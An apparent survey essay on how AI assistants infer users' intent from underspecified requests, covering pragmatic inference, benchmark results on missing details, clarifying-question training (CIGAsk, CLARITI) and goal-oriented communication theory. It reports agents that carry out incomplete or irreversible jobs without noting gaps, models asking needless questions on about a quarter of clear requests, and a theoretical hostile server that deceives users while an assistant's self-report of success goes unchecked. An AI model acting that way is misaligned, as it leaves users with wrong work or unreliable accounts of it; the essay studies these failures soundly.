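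In their example, a robot watches a person to learn whether walking on the grass is allowed. If it is, a literal person, who isn't trying to teach, walks on the grass half the time, while a pedagogic person always does, to show the robot that it is allowed. Suppose the robot starts with a 50% probability that the grass is allowed, and the person takes the pavement. The robot lowers that probability to one third if it assumes the person is literal, and to zero if it assumes the person is pedagogic. A robot that assumes the person is pedagogic will therefore be certain and wrong whenever a literal person takes the pavement even though the grass is allowed.

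Milli and Dragan proved that one of the two possible mismatches is never better than the other. Let H₀ be the literal person and H₁ the pedagogic one, and let R₀ and R₁ be robots that respond in the best way to each. For the payoff U that the person and robot share,

U(H₁,R₁) ≥ U(H₁,R₀) ≥ U(H₀,R₀) ≥ U(H₀,R₁)

The first inequality holds because R₁ is the best response to H₁. The second holds because a person who teaches R₀ does at least as well with it as one who doesn't, and the third because R₀ is the best response to H₀. Treating an ordinary person as a teacher therefore never does better than treating a teacher as an ordinary person. But if nearly everyone teaches, a robot may still do better by assuming a teacher, because what R₁ gains with teachers may outweigh what it loses with the rest.

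The pedagogic robot did worse with real people than the theorem requires. Milli and Dragan used demonstrations from 60 people crossing a grid where tiles of some colours carried penalties. Even with the people who knew that a learner would watch them, the pedagogic robot inferred the penalties slightly less accurately than the literal one, although the difference wasn't statistically significant. The pedagogic model was a better fit than the literal model for only 70% of these people. In simulations with a similar mix of pedagogic and literal people, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90% but was still better than the literal robot's, so the real people must also have departed from the model in other ways.

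Milli and Dragan show with a small example that a robot's model of people can predict their behaviour better and still lead to worse guesses about their goals. In the example, the better model matches people's behaviour exactly, but the robot's prior treats two goals as equally common when one is twice as common as the other in the data. The worse model leads to better guesses because its errors happen to compensate for the wrong prior. Similarly, an assistant that knows exactly how users phrase their requests can misjudge what they mean if it has the wrong idea of what they usually want.

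Sumers and colleagues reply that a listener can infer what kind of speaker it has instead of assuming one. Their evidence supports this for the speaker's horizon, and even the pragmatic listeners that assumed a fixed horizon beat the literal one on average. The gain came from instructions, from which a literal listener learns nothing about other mushrooms, so a reasonable guess can help a lot. Descriptions already contain general information, and assuming that speakers exaggerate when giving them did more harm than good, as Milli and Dragan's warning suggests. Milli and Dragan propose making robots simpler so that people find them easier to teach.

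### Tests on language models

Language models learn from text full of implied meanings, so they may make these inferences without anyone programming the equations. *On the Same Wavelength?* (2025) tested this with a game in which a speaker gives a clue to a number on a scale. For 70 on a scale from hot to cold, one person's clue was "early winter", and listeners guessed 76 on average. The largest models guessed about as accurately as people, and adding RSA did not significantly improve their accuracy. The models' guesses were concentrated on fewer numbers than people's, which left little uncertainty for RSA to reason about.

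RSA did help models give clues. A model proposed 32 clues and favoured those from which a listener would recover the number, so it supplied the list of alternatives itself. With clues from Qwen3 32B, a mid-sized open model, the average error of human guessers fell from 15.5 points to 11.9, compared with 9.0 for clues written by people.

How well models infer implied meaning varies with the material. *PILAPS* (Cao, Korhonen and Liu, 2026) tested eight models on 1,886 multiple-choice questions in English and Chinese about irony, indirect requests, humour and other implied meanings. In English, Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 97% on short scenarios written for testing but 86% on items taken from dialogue, and the average for all eight models fell from 74% to 55%. Running the models with built-in reasoning off or minimised may have lowered the scores. When models misread longer dialogues, they chose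 the literal meaning more often than people did. But a model that replies literally may still have inferred the intent. *They Infer What You Meant* (Kwon, 2026) detected what senders wanted in the internal states of six small models, though three of them often didn't act on it.

*When Contextual Inference Fails* (Bila, Naszádi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models stop making an inference when it proves unreliable. The models built block structures for two speakers, Pia and Lisa, who left out a colour or a number in 12 of their 20 instructions. The natural inference is that the new structure matches the last one. This was always right for Pia but only 4 times in 12 for Lisa. The models saw the intended structure after each attempt.

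All three models, which were leading systems in late 2025, made the natural inference for Pia without prompting: GPT-5.1 in 98% of cases, Claude Opus 4.5 in 92% and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 89%. They adapted less well to Lisa. Claude made the inference just as often, while GPT-5.1 fell to 79% and Gemini to 70%. On a four-point scale, GPT-5.1's confidence was 0.6 points lower with Lisa than with Pia, Gemini's 0.28 and Claude's 0.1. In a version where the models could give up a few points to ask a question, they asked Lisa hardly any more questions than Pia.

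When asked afterwards to compare the two speakers, the models said that Lisa had left out more information. Both had left out the same amount, but only Pia's omissions could be filled in from context.

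## What users leave out and what questions recover

Real requests have gaps much like those in "Clear out the old reports". In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (Wen, Dong and colleagues, 2026), three junior researchers used a deep research agent for their own work over two weeks. The agent searches the web in many steps and writes a report with citations. Whenever a report fell short, the participants rewrote the query. In 176 of 203 cases, the final query contained something that the initial one lacked. Of those 176 initial queries, 45% lacked a limit on scope (such as a period or a population), 37% a precise technical term, and 33% a preference about the answer (such as what it should compare).

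Three people are a small sample, but their omissions suggested what to remove in a larger experiment. Most studies of underspecified requests, like that one, start from a complete request, delete part of it, and score the result against the original.

### Deleting details from a complete request

Wen and colleagues used a language model to strip research questions of their scope, terms or preferences, or of all three, and checked the rewrites by hand. Three agents answered the complete and stripped versions. A judge model then scored every answer by how well it met the needs expressed in the complete question. These are the average scores, from 0 to 1, on a collection called ResearchQA:

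| Agent | Complete | No preferences | No scope | Vague terms | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu-8B | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.29 |
| GPT-5.4 with search tools | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.22 |
| Tongyi-DR | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.33 |

On two other collections, removing everything cut the scores by 26% to 53%. The agents' citations supported their claims about as often as before, so a report can be well sourced and still answer the wrong question. For instance, when the surgery was left out of a query about using a nebulised drug to stop bleeding after tonsil surgery, the agent wrote mostly about bleeding in the lungs, and its score halved.

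The searches suggest that the agents relied on their priors for such answers. When they had less information, they took fewer of their search words from the query, and more of the words had not appeared in the query, earlier searches or the documents they had found.

Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) studied software tasks, where success is easier to define. They removed one to three kinds of information, such as the error message or the steps that reproduce a fault, from descriptions of real software problems. A coding agent succeeded only if its fix passed all of the project's tests. It succeeded on 23.7% of the 700 incomplete descriptions, compared with 43.8% of the complete versions.

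In *What Users Leave Unsaid*, Choi, Son and colleagues (2026) started with incomplete requests and filled them in. They collected 653 questions with pictures from Korean websites, such as "How do I remove this?" next to a photo of a ceiling fitting. A language model with web access rewrote each question to name the object and the problem, and people checked the rewrites. The researchers scored each answer by the share of items it met on a short checklist. GPT-5 rose from 48.0% on the original questions to 57.6% on the rewrites, and the much smaller GPT-5 Nano rose from 21.2% to 43.0%. When GPT-5 could search the web, it scored only 55.6% on the original questions.

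These gains came both from clearer intent and from facts in the rewrites that the person asking may not have known, such as the name of a video game shown in a screenshot. In a pilot with 100 English questions, the gains were only 3 to 7 percentage points.

Richter, Ghamizi and Papadakis (2026), in *Automatically Evolving Prompt Guidelines for Task-Specific Optimization*, tested both the damage from missing details and a remedy. Their remedy is a written guideline for each type of task that lists what a good request should mention. For programming, the list includes the exact function names and whether the function may alter its input. The table gives results for GPT-4.1-mini, in per cent:

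| Task | Correct, complete request | Correct, incomplete request | Declined to answer incomplete request | Correct, request rewritten with guideline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 94.1 | 24.8 | 57.4 | 89.1 |
| Arithmetic word problems | 96.4 | 1.1 | 94.6 | 90.6 |
| Medical questions | 98.6 | 87.7 | 2.1 | 90.4 |
| Short programs | 77.0 | 33.9 | 0.0 | 87.6 |

A language model wrote these requests in place of real users. It could see the correct answer, which stood in for what a user would know. The program kept the guidelines that led to the most correct answers and rejected requests that copied too much of the answer's text. Richter and colleagues acknowledge that this check misses paraphrases, although they found no leaks when they inspected the guidelines. With the same access to the answer but no guideline, the model writing the requests reached only 8.9% on the arithmetic problems,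 so the guideline mattered. But it may have worked partly by getting the model to include more of the answer in the requests. On the programming problems, the rewritten requests did better than the complete ones, which raises the same doubt, though Richter and colleagues attribute this to gaps in the supposedly complete requests.

### The number of gaps and their consequences

One missing number makes an arithmetic problem unsolvable, while leaving out details about a patient lowers scores on the medical questions by only 11 percentage points. The loss therefore can't depend only on how many details are missing.

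Vijayvargiya and colleagues compared kinds of missing information by Shapley value, a measure from game theory. It is how much adding a piece of information changes the predicted chance of success, averaged in principle over every possible order of adding the pieces. Error information had the highest value at 0.183, followed by details of how to implement the fix (0.098), the expected behaviour (0.057) and references to outside material (0.036).

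Software versions and settings ranked third, although they were missing from only 3% of the 112 badly specified problem descriptions the researchers examined. The details people omit most often may therefore not be the most important ones. But the uncertainty ranges overlap, so the exact order could be due to chance.

In the file example, the answer depends on the scoring. If the score is the expected harm, as before, the order makes no difference, and each Shapley value is just the harm that the answer prevents: 0.5 for drafts, 2.5 for age and 50 for erasing. Now suppose that the job counts as a success only if everything is right. Guessing all three answers succeeds one time in eight, and each answer the assistant learns doubles its chances. The three details then have the same Shapley value:

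(1 − 1/8) / 3 ≈ 0.29

Under this score, the loss depends only on the number of gaps. Software tests are also all-or-nothing, so they can fail to distinguish an inconvenient mistake from a disastrous one.

On ResearchQA, removing all the details hurt results more than twice as much as removing any one kind. This may be weak evidence that more gaps do more damage, because an average question there contained only about 1.1 of the three kinds, by the paper's counts. The instruction for the full rewrite was to remove "all the important details", so it probably deleted more than the separate rewrites combined.

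The effect of an omission also varies greatly from case to case. One question about a drug no longer said that the disease was moderate to severe, but the agent's answer was no worse because it covered severe cases anyway. More omissions make a serious one more likely, but their number is a poor guide to how much worse the answer will be.

### Whether models notice

Wen and colleagues also classified how the agents handled the gaps. When everything was missing, the agents went ahead without showing they had noticed in 48% to 93% of cases, depending on the agent and the collection. The two agents trained specifically for research asked the user a question in at most 2% of cases, while GPT-5.4 did so in 13% to 18%. Some of GPT-5.4's lost points may come from those cases, since asking a question satisfies few rubric items.

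Agents that stated an assumption and carried on usually lost more than agents that noticed nothing. This may be because agents are more likely to notice a gap when it is large, so the result doesn't mean that stating an assumption is harmful.

The refusals in the table of guideline results fit this explanation. GPT-4.1-mini declined 94.6% of the arithmetic problems, where a missing number makes the answer impossible to calculate. It never declined a programming task, because it can nearly always write some program that fits an incomplete description. The file assistant can likewise clear out the folder in one of the eight possible ways.

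Developers can also remove a model's caution by accident. Richter and colleagues applied GEPA, a program that improves prompts automatically, to the incomplete arithmetic problems. Refusals fell from 94.6% to 15.8%, but accuracy rose only from 1.1% to 1.2%. GEPA selected prompts for correct answers, so nothing in the process favored keeping justified refusals.

Models notice missing information much more often when asked about it. Huang and colleagues gave models logic problems with missing values and asked how many they would need. The models said "none" only 0.6% of the time. This suggests that when an assistant doesn't mention a gap, it often hasn't checked for one. A developer could probably reduce such failures by having the assistant list what it doesn't know before it starts an irreversible job.

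### Forms for stating intent

Another approach is to give the user a form. Peng (2026), in *Evaluating 5W3H Structured Prompting for Intent Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, tested one with eight fields: what, why, who, when, where, how to do it, how much, and how the result should feel. Three Chinese language models worked on 60 tasks, and a judge model rated from 1 to 5 how well each result served the user's most likely intent. One-line requests averaged 4.34. Rewriting the form as ordinary prose raised the average to 4.61, but sending it as raw data lowered it to 4.09. The form helped most with business analysis and made travel planning worse.

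A follow-up, *Does Structured Intent Representation Generalize?* (2026), extended the work to English and Japanese. The third and largest study, *Structured Intent as a Protocol-Like Communication Layer* (Peng, 2026), compared the form with two popular templates, CO-STAR and RISEN. Across 3,240 results from Claude, GPT-4o and Gemini, one-line requests averaged 4.46, the eight-field form 4.93, and each of the other templates 4.98. The template scores are too close to the maximum to show which template is best. *Intent Signal Theory* (2026), a theoretical paper that builds on these studies, describes the eight-field form as outperforming the other two on "fidelity-sensitive dimensions", but the third study reported only one measure, and the form scored slightly lower on it.

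Before the experiment, nobody wrote down what the user wanted, so the judge had to infer it. Peng acknowledges that richer requests may have scored well partly because they gave the judge more to check. Peng also created the form and owns the website that fills it in.

Peng suggests that structure works by increasing the mutual information between the user's intent and the model's output. Peng offers this interpretation as an analogy and did not compute any information quantities. Computing them would have required a list of possible intents and their probabilities.

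The interpretation can't be right for one version of the form. In the third study, a language model filled in the eight fields from the same one-line request that the other models received. By the data processing inequality, its additions can't contain information about this user's intent that wasn't in that line. For "Clear out the old reports", it might write "archive, excluding drafts", but only because that is what people usually want. Such guesses may still improve the result, as a good default does.

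The form can add information if the user corrects it. In a study of 50 people, 68% changed at least one field. Average satisfaction was 3.66 out of 5 with the unedited form and 4.04 with the edited one, but everyone tried the unedited form first, on the same task, so practice may explain some of the difference.

### Buying information with a question

An assistant that asks a question spends some of the user's time to get information. One way to choose a question is by **expected information gain**, the average drop in uncertainty that the answer will bring:

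EIG(q) = H(X) − Σₐ P(a) H(X|a)

X is the request, and the sum runs over the possible answers a to question q. This is the mutual information between the request and the answer, calculated before anyone has answered.

"Clear out the old reports" leaves eight equally likely requests, or 3 bits of uncertainty. Suppose the assistant asks, "Should I erase them or archive them?" Each answer has a probability of 1/2 and leaves four requests, or 2 bits. The expected gain is therefore

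3 − (½ × 2 + ½ × 2) = 1 bit

A more specific question may gain less information. If the assistant asks, "Should I erase everything past its date, including drafts?", "yes" settles the whole request and gains 3 bits. But "yes" has a probability of only 1/8, and "no" leaves seven possible requests, or 2.81 bits of uncertainty. The expected gain is 0.54 bits.

The assistant could instead choose questions by their value of information, meaning their expected effect on the result. The next table uses the same harms as before and assumes that answering a question takes the user 1 unit of effort.

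| Question | Expected gain in bits | Expected harm prevented | After the cost of asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erase or archive? | 1 | 50 | 49 |
| Old by date or by version? | 1 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Include drafts? | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Erase everything past its date, including drafts? | 0.54 | 13.25 | 12.25 |

Expected information gain scores the three simple questions equally, although the one about drafts isn't worth the user's time. It ranks the specific question last, even though that question prevents more than five times as much harm as the one about age. This is because "no" makes archiving slightly more likely than erasing, and "yes" removes all doubt about the most harmful mistake.

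To choose a question by its effect, the assistant must know how much each mistake matters, and it may not. Expected information gain requires only probabilities, so it is easier to use, and it works well when all mistakes matter about equally, as in the guessing game Twenty Questions. Huang and colleagues found that models whose questions had a higher expected gain generally identified the target more often. But some models asked equally informative questions and still differed a lot in accuracy because they used the answers differently. When the researchers gave several models the same finished conversation, the stronger ones identified the target more reliably.

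### Training a model to ask

A model can learn to ask useful questions if its training rewards them. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) presents CIGAsk, a training method that adds two signals to the usual reward for a correct final answer.

- **Counterfactual information gain** scores how useful a question was. A frozen copy of the model calculates the probability of the correct answer twice, once with the user's reply in the conversation and once with the reply deleted. The score is the logarithm of the first probability minus the logarithm of the second.
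- **The asymmetric ambiguity bonus** scores the decision to ask. The model gains 0.3 for asking about a request labelled ambiguous, and loses 0.3 for failing to ask. It also loses 0.3 for asking about a clear request. Answering a clear request directly earns no bonus.

Unlike expected information gain, the counterfactual score measures how much a particular reply helped, so it can be negative. Computing it requires the correct answer, which is available in training but not in real use. A reply that raises the probability of the correct answer from 1/8 to 1/4 scores 0.69, the natural-log equivalent of one bit. If a folder contains no drafts, a reply about drafts should score close to zero because it doesn't change what the assistant should do. In this respect, the score is closer to a measure of effect than to a count of bits about the request. It still doesn't account for how bad a mistake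 would be.

Li and colleagues tested the method mainly on questions about financial tables. In a typical ambiguous question, the user asks for an amount without saying which year. When a model prompted to ask questions asked for "more context", the simulated user just repeated the request, and the model answered wrongly. The trained model asked which period the user meant and answered correctly. The table gives results for models with 7 billion parameters. Accuracy measures the overlap between the model's answer and the correct one, on a scale from 0 to 1.

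| Method | Accuracy | Asks when ambiguous | Asks when clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always asks | 0.177 | 100% | 100% |
| Never asks | 0.312 | 0% | 0% |
| Decides for itself, no training | 0.481 | 33% | 41% |
| Never asks, after training on examples | 0.581 | 0% | 0% |
| CIGAsk without either signal | 0.683 | 9% | 4% |
| CIGAsk without the bonus | 0.736 | 17% | 4% |
| CIGAsk without the information score | 0.744 | 76% | 17% |
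| CIGAsk | 0.795 | 87% | 26% |

Always asking was worse than never asking, and the untrained model that could decide whether to ask did so more often for clear questions than for ambiguous ones. The model learned when to ask from the bonus, and the information score made its questions more useful. Accuracy fell to 0.607 when the model being trained calculated its own information score instead of the frozen copy doing so. All of these figures come from single training runs.

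The model still asked an unnecessary query on a quarter of the clear questions, which matters because clear questions are so common. If 16% of the test questions were ambiguous, as in the dataset overall, then out of every 100 questions the model asked about roughly 14 of the 16 ambiguous ones and 22 of the 84 clear ones, so about three in five of its queries were unnecessary. It asked less often on two sets of general knowledge questions, at 6% and 9% of the time.

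### Knowing what to ask and when to stop

CIGAsk's example is missing only one fact, the year. The evaluation by Huang and colleagues uses problems with one to four missing values, where the researchers can calculate exactly which values are sufficient for an answer. The models nearly always recognised that something was missing, but when two or more values were missing, fewer than half of their estimates of the number were correct. With two missing, they guessed too low over four times as often as too high.

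The models were worse at choosing what to ask for. When they had to list all the missing values at once, no model got the list exactly right more than 40% of the time with two values missing, or 20% with three. Telling them how many were missing helped only a little. In a conversation, they often stopped asking before they had enough information to determine the answer.

Models usually recovered from a poor first question. On logic problems, twelve of fourteen models did almost as well when only their second question was useful as when their first was, with a gap of at most 5 percentage points. With the same number of questions, models often learned more by asking over several turns than by asking everything at once, because each answer can guide the next question. In medical problems based on clinical guidelines, models that had collected every relevant fact were less accurate if they had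 asked in the wrong order.

These results favour an assistant that asks one question at a time and keeps asking. But a user may prefer answering three questions in one message to returning to the computer three times. Huang and colleagues treat all questions as equally burdensome, though they note that real ones differ in effort, delay and risk.

### Questions that cost too much

A question is wasted if the user can't answer it. If the user has only a 30% chance of knowing whether the company judges reports by date or by version, the question about age prevents 0.75 units of harm on average instead of 2.5. Asking imposes a burden of 1 unit, so the question is no longer worth asking.

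Vijayvargiya and colleagues trained a small model, CLARITI, to allow for this. Its reward has four equal parts. It favours questions that the request hasn't already answered, that aren't generic or repetitive, that the user can probably answer, and that concern the kinds of information with the highest Shapley values. This last part is a rough way of choosing by effect. CLARITI asks its questions before a separate coding agent starts work. On 250 incomplete software tasks, the results were:

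| Questions from | Tasks solved | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 22.4% | 0 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 29.6% | 5.2 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| Nobody, but with the complete description | 41.6% | 0 |

CLARITI's questions recovered three quarters of the loss. It solved only three more tasks than GPT-5, so the more important result is that it needed about 40% fewer questions. It asked for error information in 26% of its questions, compared with 10% for GPT-5. Without the reward for choosing important information, the agent solved only 32.0% of the tasks.

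Only about 37% of either model's questions were answerable, meaning they asked for something that the complete description included and the incomplete one left out. Without the reward for answerable questions, the share of tasks solved fell to 24.4%, barely better than asking nothing. Vijayvargiya and colleagues conclude that unanswerable questions clutter the agent's context and do active harm. But the share of answerable questions fell only from 37% to 34%, so the drop in solved tasks may have another cause.

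The number of questions also understates the effort of answering them. In one question, GPT-5 asked the user to build a minimal project, supply an intermediate file, and work out whether some unwanted spaces were explicit or came from the typesetting program. That counts the same as asking for a version number. For one task, GPT-5 asked only questions that the user couldn't answer, and CLARITI asked none. Asking none was better there, though the coding agent still had to guess.

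A model can also use guidelines as a checklist for what to ask the user. When Richter and colleagues added their guidelines to the model's standing instructions, success rose by about 33 percentage points on the programming tasks and 14 on the arithmetic problems. Those gains came after ten turns of conversation, which is a lot for someone who wants a short program.

### Users who already know the answer

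In all of these benchmarks, a complete request, or a correct answer that stands in for one, exists before the model starts. In the experiments where the model asks questions, a simulated user can consult that information to reply. For CIGAsk, GPT-4o plays the user and has access to the request's intended meaning. For CLARITI, the answers come from the complete description. These simulated users reply immediately, don't get annoyed and never change their minds.

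This makes the experiments easy to score, and it suits cases where the user forgot to mention something. If someone didn't paste a stack trace that was on their screen, the complete description is a reasonable stand-in for what they know. It is less suitable when the intent forms during the work. Even the participants who supplied the categories for the deep research study wrote their final queries after reading at least one report. Some may have learned a technical term from that report, so they couldn't have included it in their first query.

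The complete request also determines which answers count as failures. If it includes the instruction "exclude drafts" but the real user doesn't care either way, the benchmark would fail an assistant for including them and reward it for asking a question the user would find pointless. If the user has never thought about drafts, a simulated user would answer immediately, while the real one might have to open the folder and look.

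## Communicating without a shared language or shared concepts

Weaver argued that if Mr. Y suspects Mr. X has misunderstood him, no finite amount of further talk can completely clear it up. Mr. X might answer "Certainly, I do" without having understood the question. To show that this was not silly, Weaver repeated the exchange with the question in Polish and the answer in Japanese. The best remedy he could offer was to explain things in words already made clear "by operational means", that is, through what people do with them. The word for "yes" is quick to learn this way in any language.

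A user who types "Archive the old reports" can check the result by opening the archive. If the right reports are there, it hardly matters what "archive" meant to the assistant. From 2007, the computer scientists Brendan Juba, Madhu Sudan and Oded Goldreich built a theory of communication on this idea. Unlike the work on mismatched priors, their theory does not assume that the sender and receiver share a dictionary.

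### Goals defined by outcomes

The problem is common in engineering. Juba, in *Compatibility among Diversity*, gives the example of the Mars Climate Orbiter, a spacecraft lost because of a mismatch in units. One team's program sent numbers in imperial units, and they arrived intact, but another team's program processed them as metric.

*A Theory of Goal-Oriented Communication* (Goldreich, Juba and Sudan, 2011) models three parties: a user who wants something, a server that might help, and the environment they both act on. A referee looks only at the environment and decides whether the user's goal has been achieved. The goal is therefore defined without reference to messages, and it stays the same whatever language the server uses. Juba writes that, in Weaver's terms, the theory goes straight from level A to level C. It skips level B because we have no grounds for assuming that a precise mapping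 from symbols to meanings exists.

The theory needs three definitions:

- A server is **helpful** if at least one user strategy would achieve the goal with it, whatever state everything starts in.
- **Sensing** is a yes/no signal that the user computes from what they can see. It is safe if failure always leads to a negative signal sooner or later, and viable if the negative signals stop when the user follows a suitable strategy.
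- A user strategy is **universal** for a class of servers if it achieves the goal with every one of them.

Suppose a user wants some reports archived. One kind of assistant does as it is told, and another erases files when told to archive them and archives files when told to erase them. Both are helpful, because a user who knew which kind they had could get the reports archived. But if the user doesn't know which kind they have and can't see what happens to the files, no single strategy works with both. Once the user can look in the archive, they can simply type "archive", check, and switch to "erase" if the reports aren't there. Goldreich and colleagues use the same example with two printers, one of which swaps every 0 and 1.

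Their main theorem generalises this. Suppose that for each server in a class, some user strategy achieves the goal and comes with sensing that is viable with that server and safe with every server in the class. Then a universal strategy exists for the whole class. The proof constructs it:

1. List all the possible user strategies.
2. Follow the first one, ignoring negative signals for a grace period so that the server can recover from any earlier confusion.
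3. After that, move to the next strategy as soon as a negative signal appears.

The user eventually drops any strategy that fails, because safety guarantees that it will produce a negative signal. They keep a suitable strategy once they reach it, because viability means that no negative signals appear after the grace period. Only a finite number of strategies come before the suitable one, so the search ends. If even a suitable strategy may set off a false alarm up to a third of the time, the user might drop it by mistake, so the list has to keep returning to earlier strategies, in the order 1, 1, 2, 1, 2, 3 and so on.

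With the second kind of assistant, the user in the example has lost the first batch of reports by the time they check. The theory allows this because it assumes the user has an endless series of jobs, and counts the goal as achieved if only finitely many of them fail. *Brief Announcement* (Goldreich, Juba and Sudan, 2011), a summary of the theory, limits it to "forgiving" goals, where success is still possible after any finite run of mistakes. This excludes goals such as keeping the only copy of a contract.

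Goldreich and colleagues also study a safer way to search, which they call exploration. The user tries out strategies on small cases that don't matter, such as a folder of copies, then uses what they learn on the real ones. The result for exploration assumes the user can reset the server before each session, so nothing from one session affects the next. Users can reset many AI assistants by starting a new conversation, provided the assistant keeps no memory of the old one and the files are restored.

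### What the search costs

Trying every strategy is slow, but Goldreich and colleagues prove that in general nothing much faster is possible. Their proof uses servers that each ignore any message that doesn't begin with the server's password. A user who knows the password makes no more mistakes than they would with an unprotected server. A universal user has to work with all of these servers without knowing their passwords, so it can do little better than try the passwords one by one.

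If the password has ℓ bits, there are 2^ℓ possibilities, and after m messages the chance of having hit on the right one is at most m/2^ℓ. A user who has sent half as many messages as there are passwords therefore still has at least an even chance of having achieved nothing. It follows that for some password, the expected number of errors is at least

2^(ℓ−2)

when the referee gives a verdict at every step. This is 262,144 errors for a 20-bit password. If the referee can suspend judgment for long stretches, fewer steps count as errors, and the bound is 2^((ℓ−3)/2), or about 362. In both cases each extra bit that the user doesn't know multiplies the bound, by 2 in the first case and by about 1.4 in the second.

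Ghazi and colleagues therefore describe these solutions as "much slower" than those for people who share most of their context. The delay depends on how far down the list the suitable strategy comes, so a user can reduce it by first trying the strategies most likely to work. Someone with good reason to think an assistant understands English can start with English, and will lose no time if they are right.

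Juba describes later work with Sudan that makes this more precise. Suppose a server's designers made it work quickly for most users in a certain population. A new user who picks strategies at random from a similar population will do about as well as a typical member of the original one, apart from a constant factor and a penalty for the difference between the two populations. An AI model trained on text by millions of people, and then on feedback about its replies, is close to this favourable case. The password bound applies to it mainly when a request depends on something arbitrary that the training didn't cover, such as one company's private code for closed projects.

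### When the user can't check the result

A user can achieve some goals without sensing. Goldreich and colleagues describe a task in which the right message only has to reach the environment at some point during each session, and wrong messages do no harm. For example, a user who doesn't know which language an auditor reads can notify the auditor by sending the notice in every language, without needing a reply. This doesn't work for requests to an assistant that can erase files, because a wrong attempt can do harm.

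It also doesn't work when the user has to stop at some point and be confident that the job is done. For such finite goals, according to Juba, a user strategy that works with every server in a class exists if and only if there is sensing that is safe for the class and viable with every server in it. The search described above shows that such sensing is sufficient. It is also necessary, because if a strategy stops only when the goal has been achieved, its stopping is a reliable signal of success.

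In an early draft, *Towards Universal Semantic Communication*, Juba and Sudan (2007) worked out how much this limits a user who wants answers to hard questions. Bob, the user, has an ordinary computer, and Alice can solve any problem. If Bob understood and trusted Alice completely, he could get the answer to any yes/no question. If he doesn't know her language, he can get reliable answers only to problems in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve using memory that grows moderately with the size of the problem, however long it takes.

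PSPACE was already known from the theory of interactive proofs as exactly the class of problems that a weak checker can settle by questioning a powerful prover who may be lying. A user who trusts the other party but doesn't share its language can therefore learn no more than one who shares the language but doesn't trust the other party, because both can accept only answers they can verify by further questioning. Juba and Sudan prove that for any problem outside PSPACE, whatever method Bob uses, some Alice who would help somebody else misleads him.

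They also point out that some misunderstandings can't be detected and don't need to be. If Alice uses "left" to mean right and "clockwise" to mean anticlockwise, and swaps every related word to match, the conversation makes sense to both her and Bob. Bob has to count this as success unless something he cares about depends on the difference.

PSPACE contains many problems that Bob could never solve by himself, so checking an answer is much less demanding than finding it. In one of Juba's examples, a user with very little memory gets a large computer to return a full record of its calculation, then checks random steps. This saves memory, but not necessarily time. If one step is wrong in a record of 10,000 steps, the user needs about 30,000 random checks to have a 95% chance of finding it. Someone reviewing an assistant's log of 10,000 files would do better to check each entry once, though they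 wanted to avoid that work.

A check has to withstand deception as well as honest confusion. Juba reports a theorem that if sensing is safe with every helpful server, it is safe with every server, including hostile ones. This holds because a server counts as helpful if it helps anyone at all, even if it cooperates only with people who start each message with a long code and deceives everyone else. A check that a hostile server could fool would also fail with one of these helpful servers. By this standard, an assistant's own statement that the job went well does not work as sensing.

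Suppose the user asks which of the old reports might matter in a future lawsuit. The assistant returns a list, but the user isn't a lawyer and won't know for years whether it was right. Without a safe check, no way of phrasing the request or following it up can guarantee a good answer from every assistant that would be helpful to someone. The list can still be useful, because the impossibility results cover large classes of servers, with the worst one chosen for each user, and the main theorem is trivial for a class that contains a single known server. But the user's confidence in the list has to come from what they already know about this assistant, such as its record on questions that lawyers have checked, rather than from the conversation.

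### Agents that draw different distinctions

Two sides that lack common words may also divide the world up differently. *Semantic Rate-Distortion for Bounded Multi-Agent Communication*, by Anthony Nixon, derives the meanings available to an agent from the size of its memory. An agent in this model is a machine with a fixed number of memory states. At each step it receives an observation, moves to another memory state and chooses an action.

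The model puts two histories of observations in the same class if no machine with the agent's number of memory states could act in a way that leads to different future observations after one history than after the other. These classes are the agent's possible meanings. More memory allows more strategies that might reveal a difference, so each class of the agent with less memory consists of one or more classes of the agent with more.

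In the paper's illustration, agent A has five classes and agent B has two, so one of B's classes must contain at least three of A's. If A can send only one bit at each step, it has two possible messages, and at least two of those three classes must share one. B can't tell these two apart, whatever code A uses, because it receives the same message and observes the same class of its own in both cases.

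The main worked case is a small simulated chain of five places. An agent with 16 memory states has 781 classes over the histories considered, and an agent with one memory state has 289. Since 289 pairs make only 578, at least one of the coarse classes must contain three or more of the fine ones, so one bit per step can't be enough to separate them all. Nixon's critical rate is the minimum mentioned earlier, the difference between the logarithms:

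log₂ 781 − log₂ 289 = 9.61 − 8.17 ≈ 1.43 bits per step

It is the average amount the sender would have to supply if each agent's classes all came up equally often. According to the theorem, any protocol loses some of the sender's intent below the critical rate.

"Intent" here means the combination of the sender's beliefs about the state of the world, its probabilities for each action, and the reward it expects. Confusing two situations that call for the same action but different beliefs still counts as a loss of intent. For example, if an assistant archives both superseded and out-of-date reports, failing to convey which kind a report was would count as a loss even if the user doesn't care. Nixon acknowledges that the bounds count all distinctions equally, and that counting only those that affect the best action or its value could reduce the required rate substantially.

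The required rate also depends on how often each situation arises. When these frequencies are known, the relevant quantity is the conditional entropy H(Q_A|Q_B), the uncertainty about the sender's class that remains once the receiver's class is known. In the chain, it was 0.29 bits per step when the agents acted at random and 0.08 when they followed nearly optimal strategies. With the nearly optimal strategies, a sender that ignored what the receiver could work out would need 2.39 bits per step, about thirty times as many.

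Class frequencies can raise the number of bits required as well as lower it, so the 1.43 bits that Nixon calls the worst case may not be an upper limit. In the illustration with five fine classes and two coarse ones, the difference between the logarithms is 1.32 bits. If the agents were always in the coarse class that contains three fine ones, and those three were equally common, the sender would need log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits.

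#### What the experiments found

Nixon ran simulations in eight environments, measuring distortion by the difference in the two agents' beliefs plus a penalty when their actions differed. In the chain, distortion began to fall sharply near 1.4 bits per step, as the theory suggests. It took far more bits to make it small. A further test set a limit on distortion that tightened as the agents looked further ahead:

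| Steps ahead | Critical rate from class counts | Bits per step needed in the simulation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.43 | 5 |
| 3 | 0.79 | 8 |
| 4 | 1.43 | 10 |
| 5 | 2.29 | 12 |

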